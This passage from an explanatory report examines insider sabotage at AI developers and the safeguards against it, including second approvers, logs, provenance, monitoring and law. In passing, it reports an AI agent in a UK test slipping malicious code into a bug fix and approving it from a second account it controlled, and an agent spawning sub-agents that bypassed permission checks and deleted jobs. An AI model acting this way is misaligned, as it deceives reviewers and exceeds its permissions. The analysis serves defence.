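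Permissions can also be wider than the owner intended. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using the models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights, but Anthropic's own monitoring apparently hadn't caught them.

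Narrow rights offer little protection against people whose job is to change the system, such as Lloyd at Omega. Multi-party approval, a rule that no one person can make a given change alone, is meant to guard against them. It would probably have stopped the logic bombs if it had covered every program on the servers, and it would have stopped xAI's February 2025 prompt change. Banerjee and Aarne would also apply it to changes to datasets and data filters and to model releases, with an independent check that the released model matches the approved checkpoint.

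If 200 engineers each make five changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every change takes 250 hours a week, or about six engineers working full time. If a tenth of the changes affect training code, data filters, system prompts or the release process, reviewing only those takes 25 hours a week. These figures are illustrative, but a company that doesn't have time to review every change can probably still review the ones where sabotage would do the most damage.

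Approval rules fail when the system counts accounts instead of people, as LiteLLM's did in October 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, describes a similar result from a UK AI Security Institute test that July. The test gave AI models internet access without their normal safeguards. In one run, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. Requiring each approver to use a physical security key makes it harder for one person to approve a change from several accounts, and assigning reviewers at random stops a saboteur from choosing a friend. The software also has to enforce the rule. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but its servers evidently accepted a prompt that had not gone through it.

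Ending access promptly is the least burdensome of these measures. If Fannie Mae and the Washington contractor had closed every account before the dismissal meetings, Makwana and Muneeb Akhter could hardly have acted as they did. The main drawback is that honest employees may find it humiliating to lose their email before they hear the news. Employers also need to recover equipment (Boden kept a radio), cancel keys (LiteLLM left a published key active) and remove the old permissions of people who change teams (Wang still worked for the company whose files he deleted).

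Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, according to ai.rud.is. That alone would not have stopped Akhter, who finished within an hour of logging in and whose account still worked. Permission that expired after each task would have been a better defence. Neither measure helps if malicious code has already been planted in the system, and at Eaton, closing the account triggered it.

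### Records that a saboteur cannot rewrite

An administrator who can delete files can often delete the record of having done so. A protected log prevents this by sending each entry to a separate system where the administrator can't change it, such as storage that accepts new data but never overwrites the old. Such a log would not have stopped Boden, but it could have shortened the search for him. At ByteDance, a record of which account had changed shared code or stopped each job might have settled much of the dispute among Tian, the company and the other intern he blamed.

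The main costs of logging are storage and the staff time to read the logs, since an unread log is useful only after the damage. Logs can also have gaps. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had not been logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that the employee meant harm, but the company would have had the same difficulty proving sabotage if someone had deliberately used an unlogged agent to delete those jobs.

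The same report describes a setting that turned off the biological-risk filters on traffic from outside contractors for 11 months. It also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so a review of the flags would have found nothing wrong. The setting that disables a safeguard should not also disable its log.

A provenance record is a verifiable account of where code, data or weights came from and who changed them. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the source and date of each web page, every filter or other transformation applied to the data, and which model wrote each synthetic example. They also suggest planting known malicious samples from time to time to check whether the filters still catch them, because a missed sample may mean that someone has weakened a filter.

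These records are most useful after a company discovers sabotage. If it learns that someone corrupted a data filter in March, it can use them to list the datasets that have passed through the filter since then and the models trained on those datasets. Without the records, it may have to distrust all its datasets and models.

Reproducible builds are a stronger check for software. Anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical program, so outsiders can confirm that a published program matches its source. This check would have exposed the March 2026 versions of LiteLLM, which had no counterpart in the public source. It would have caught the XZ Utils backdoor only if people had built from the repository, because building from Tan's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, so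 its provenance looked correct.

Signed checkpoints protect weights in storage. The training system computes a fingerprint of the saved file and signs it with a secret key. Before anyone loads the file, a program recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If even one weight has changed, the two won't match. At two gigabytes a second, fingerprinting a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, and splitting the work between machines shortens this. The signature proves only that the file has not changed since the system signed it, so a model trained on poisoned data will still pass the check.

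### Limiting and repairing the damage

Staged release would have been especially useful to xAI in May 2025. If the new prompt had gone to 1% of users for the first hour, someone checking those replies would soon have noticed Grok discussing South Africa under posts about baseball. An hour's delay does little harm for most prompt changes but more for an urgent security fix, which is why CrowdStrike used to send its threat files to everyone at once.

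A staged release would not catch a logic bomb set for a date after the rollout ends, because the first machines to receive the code would work normally until then. It is also weak against a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the first users' conversations.

Offline copies are backups that someone who controls the main system cannot reach. At Omega the backups failed because Lloyd looked after them. Someone else should therefore keep the copies and occasionally restore one to make sure it works. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte a month, a second copy of the 89 terabytes that Wang deleted would cost about $21,000 a year, less than the roughly $30,000 the court awarded for repairs.

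Backups are less helpful when a change is subtle, because the backup system copies the altered data before anyone notices. Keeping a few much older backups makes it more likely that a clean one survives, and takes far less storage than keeping every backup.

### The safeguards against the cases

In the table, "stop" means the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm, and "limit" means it would have made the harm less likely, smaller or shorter. A dash means little or no effect. "Failed" means the safeguard existed and somebody got around it. The ByteDance row assumes the company's allegations are true. Signed checkpoints have no column because nobody is clearly known to have altered a saved model in any of these cases. They might have helped at ByteDance if the anonymous claims about tampering with shared models are right.

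| Case | Narrow rights | Second approver | Access ended in time | Protected logs | Provenance and rebuilding | Staged release | Offline copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Stop | Stop | – | Limit | Limit | – | – |
| Beijing deletion | Stop | Stop | Stop | – | – | – | Limit |
| Grok, February 2025 | Limit | Stop | – | – | – | Limit | – |
| Grok, May 2025 | Limit | Failed | – | – | Limit | Limit | – |
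| Omega | – | Stop | – | Limit | Limit | – | Limit |
| UBS | Limit | Stop | – | Limit | Limit | – | Limit |
| Fannie Mae | Limit | Stop | Stop | – | Limit | – | Limit |
| Eaton | Limit | Stop | Backfired | Limit | Limit | – | – |
| Government databases | Limit | Stop | Stop | – | – | – | Limit |
| Maroochy | – | – | Stop | Limit | – | – | – |
| XZ Utils | – | Limit | – | – | Limit | Limit | – |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Limit | Failed | Stop | – | Failed | Limit | – |

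A second approver would probably have stopped eight of the 12 cases, more than any other measure. This estimate assumes the approver reads the change, and it probably overstates how well approval works against subtle sabotage, which rarely appears in the record. Ending access in time would have stopped five cases, including Maroochy, where the council's contractor needed to recover its equipment. These two measures are the obvious place to start for companies that can't adopt every safeguard at once.

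### RAND's security levels

The most influential guidance on securing AI models concerns theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. These attackers are amateurs (level 1), professional criminals looking for easy targets (level 2), cybercrime syndicates and insiders (level 3), leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations (level 4), and the same services in their highest-priority operations (level 5). According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for each kind of attacker.

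Placing insiders at level 3 makes sense for a disgruntled employee acting alone, but an engineer working for an intelligence service has that service's help as well as his own access. A company could therefore meet level 3 and still be unprepared for this second kind of insider, the kind that worries governments most.

A thief needs permission to read a model's weights and a way to copy them out of the company's systems, while a saboteur needs permission to change something but doesn't have to take anything out. RAND advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with access to weights, set up insider threat programmes, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. All three measures can also protect against sabotage if the company covers people who can edit training code and data, and asks the simulated attackers to try to damage a model as well as steal one.

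The ten controls for weight security in Anthropic's August 2026 report differ in how well they work against theft and sabotage. Limits on outgoing data and on where staff may store files make theft slow and easy to notice, but hardly affect sabotage. Two-person approval, physical security keys, separate networks and central monitoring can help against both. A rule that machines run only approved programs stops an unknown program, but not a harmful change to an approved one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to research secrets and lists 44 ways to obtain them, but it also deals with disclosure rather than sabotage.

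### What developers say about insiders

Anthropic has been unusually open about this weakness. Its main set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was originally meant to stop all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. The policy at the time counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. That would have included many of the engineers who train a model, however simple their plans.

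According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still states in the August 2026 report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, and that no developer of the most advanced models, including itself, can currently defend against them. It also withheld its caveats on six of the ten weight-security controls from the public version. This is reasonable, since the caveats might help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't tell how well those controls work.

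Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, proposes a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, developers should be able to argue that even malicious staff with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument must account for unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This would address the problem of senior leaders who can override security. However, Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard on its own. In October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, so it is at least working out what meeting the standard would take.

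OpenAI and Google DeepMind say less in the passages that Delaney and colleagues quoted in April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses internal use in which a model might undermine human control, which is a different danger from a staff member tampering with the model. Neither company acknowledges a gap like Anthropic's in these passages, but that is no reason to think either company's defences are stronger.

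### What a second approver can check when AI writes the code

Reviewers now have a harder job because people write much less of the code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In August it put the share at a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The engineer who submits a change may not have read all of it, so the reviewer could be the first person to read it in full.

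If AI triples the number of changes in the 200-engineer example, full review takes 750 hours a week, the work of about 19 full-time engineers, instead of 250 hours. A company that keeps the old number of reviewers has to cut each review from 15 minutes to five. If reviewers then miss 60 per cent of sabotage instead of 30, about 61 per cent of attempts get through by the earlier calculation, up from 31.

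AI can do some of the reviewing without getting tired. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss its own flaws, and an insider who has corrupted the model has also corrupted the review. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how much AI-written code goes into use without human review, what fraction of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch, and how often the monitors raise false alarms. A company could measure the fraction caught by planting harmless faults in ordinary code changes.

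Without reading much, human approvers can still check who requested a change, whether its stated purpose explains every file it alters, and whether it touches training data, evaluations or the rules for approval. A fix to a display bug that also edits a data filter is worth questioning, even if the code looks fine. Approvers can also insist that large changes be split into smaller ones.

When an engineer uses a model to write code, the instructions are a new kind of evidence. An engineer who asks for a harmful change has to describe at least part of it, and the company can keep that description. A reviewer can compare the instructions with the resulting code, and an investigator may find evidence of intent in them, which is rarely clear from code alone. This works only if the engineer uses a logged tool, and a saboteur can still type a few lines by hand. Auditors often miss behaviours planted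 in finished models, so the company should still try to catch harmful changes before training begins.

### Monitoring staff

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by staff. Some employees with nothing to hide will still object, because logs of their work can reveal their health, their politics or what they think of their manager. A company that collects such information to catch saboteurs may also later use it for something else.

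The best reply is to monitor systems instead of people. To catch sabotage, a company mainly needs to know who changed code, data, prompts or weights, and it can learn that without reading private messages. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic already monitors AI use selectively, checking 25 per cent of the high-impact actions taken through common coding tools but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the lower rate, someone who left traces in 100 exchanges would have about an 18 per cent chance of having at least one checked. A higher rate would catch more sabotage but also expose more of everyone's ordinary work.

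False accusations are harder to avoid. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 people, one in 10,000 of them attempts sabotage each year, and the system flags 80 per cent of saboteurs and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 20 innocent people a year and one saboteur every six years, or roughly 125 innocent people for each guilty one. The system can still be worthwhile if a flag leads only to a discreet check of the change itself, but it becomes harmful if managers treat a flag as evidence of guilt or suspend people before anyone has looked for an innocent explanation.

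Monitoring can also damage trust. Judging by CERT's case files, heavy-handed control can deepen the grievances that lead to sabotage, and staff who feel watched may stop reporting their own mistakes. One argument for monitoring is that a good log also protects honest staff. At ByteDance, such a log might have cleared the other intern, and after the May 2025 change to Grok, it could have spared xAI's employees general suspicion. This argument is convincing only if the rules apply to senior managers too and an accused employee can see the relevant records.

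The most serious objection is that a company could use its monitoring against whistleblowers. An employee who collects evidence of a hidden danger may read files outside their normal work and copy some of them, just as a thief would. But a whistleblower seldom needs to change anything, so a system that detects only unauthorised changes would catch saboteurs without flagging most whistleblowers. AI companies also want to catch thieves, though, so they will monitor who reads and copies files too.

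Whistleblowers therefore need a way to report problems that does not depend on the people they are reporting. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports of breaches and offers more than one recipient. The company also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and says its agreements with staff will not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If a report concerns the officer responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. This requirement does not cover reports about the chief executive, though the board gets a quarterly summary of all reports. An anonymous channel is also less reassuring if the company logs everything its staff do, so the people who handle reports should not have access to those logs.

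### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from the internal use of their models. SB 53 comes closest to addressing insider sabotage, because the plan must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither act sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply by describing weak protection against insiders and then providing it.

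SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury. An unauthorised change to a model's weights automatically counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer could probably keep most cases of sabotage secret. A change like the ones to Grok's prompt would not normally qualify, since it alters no weights. The act does protect employees who work on serious safety risks against retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger.

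The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not state explicitly whether this covers internal use. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must protect against insider threats, including theft and sabotage by the models themselves. They must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

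Prosecutors in China, the United States and Australia have convicted insiders who damaged computer systems, but laws that punish saboteurs do not require employers to take precautions. The two measures that would have stopped the most cases are having a second person approve each change and closing an employee's accounts before dismissal. As Delaney and colleagues describe the three AI frameworks, none requires developers to take either measure.
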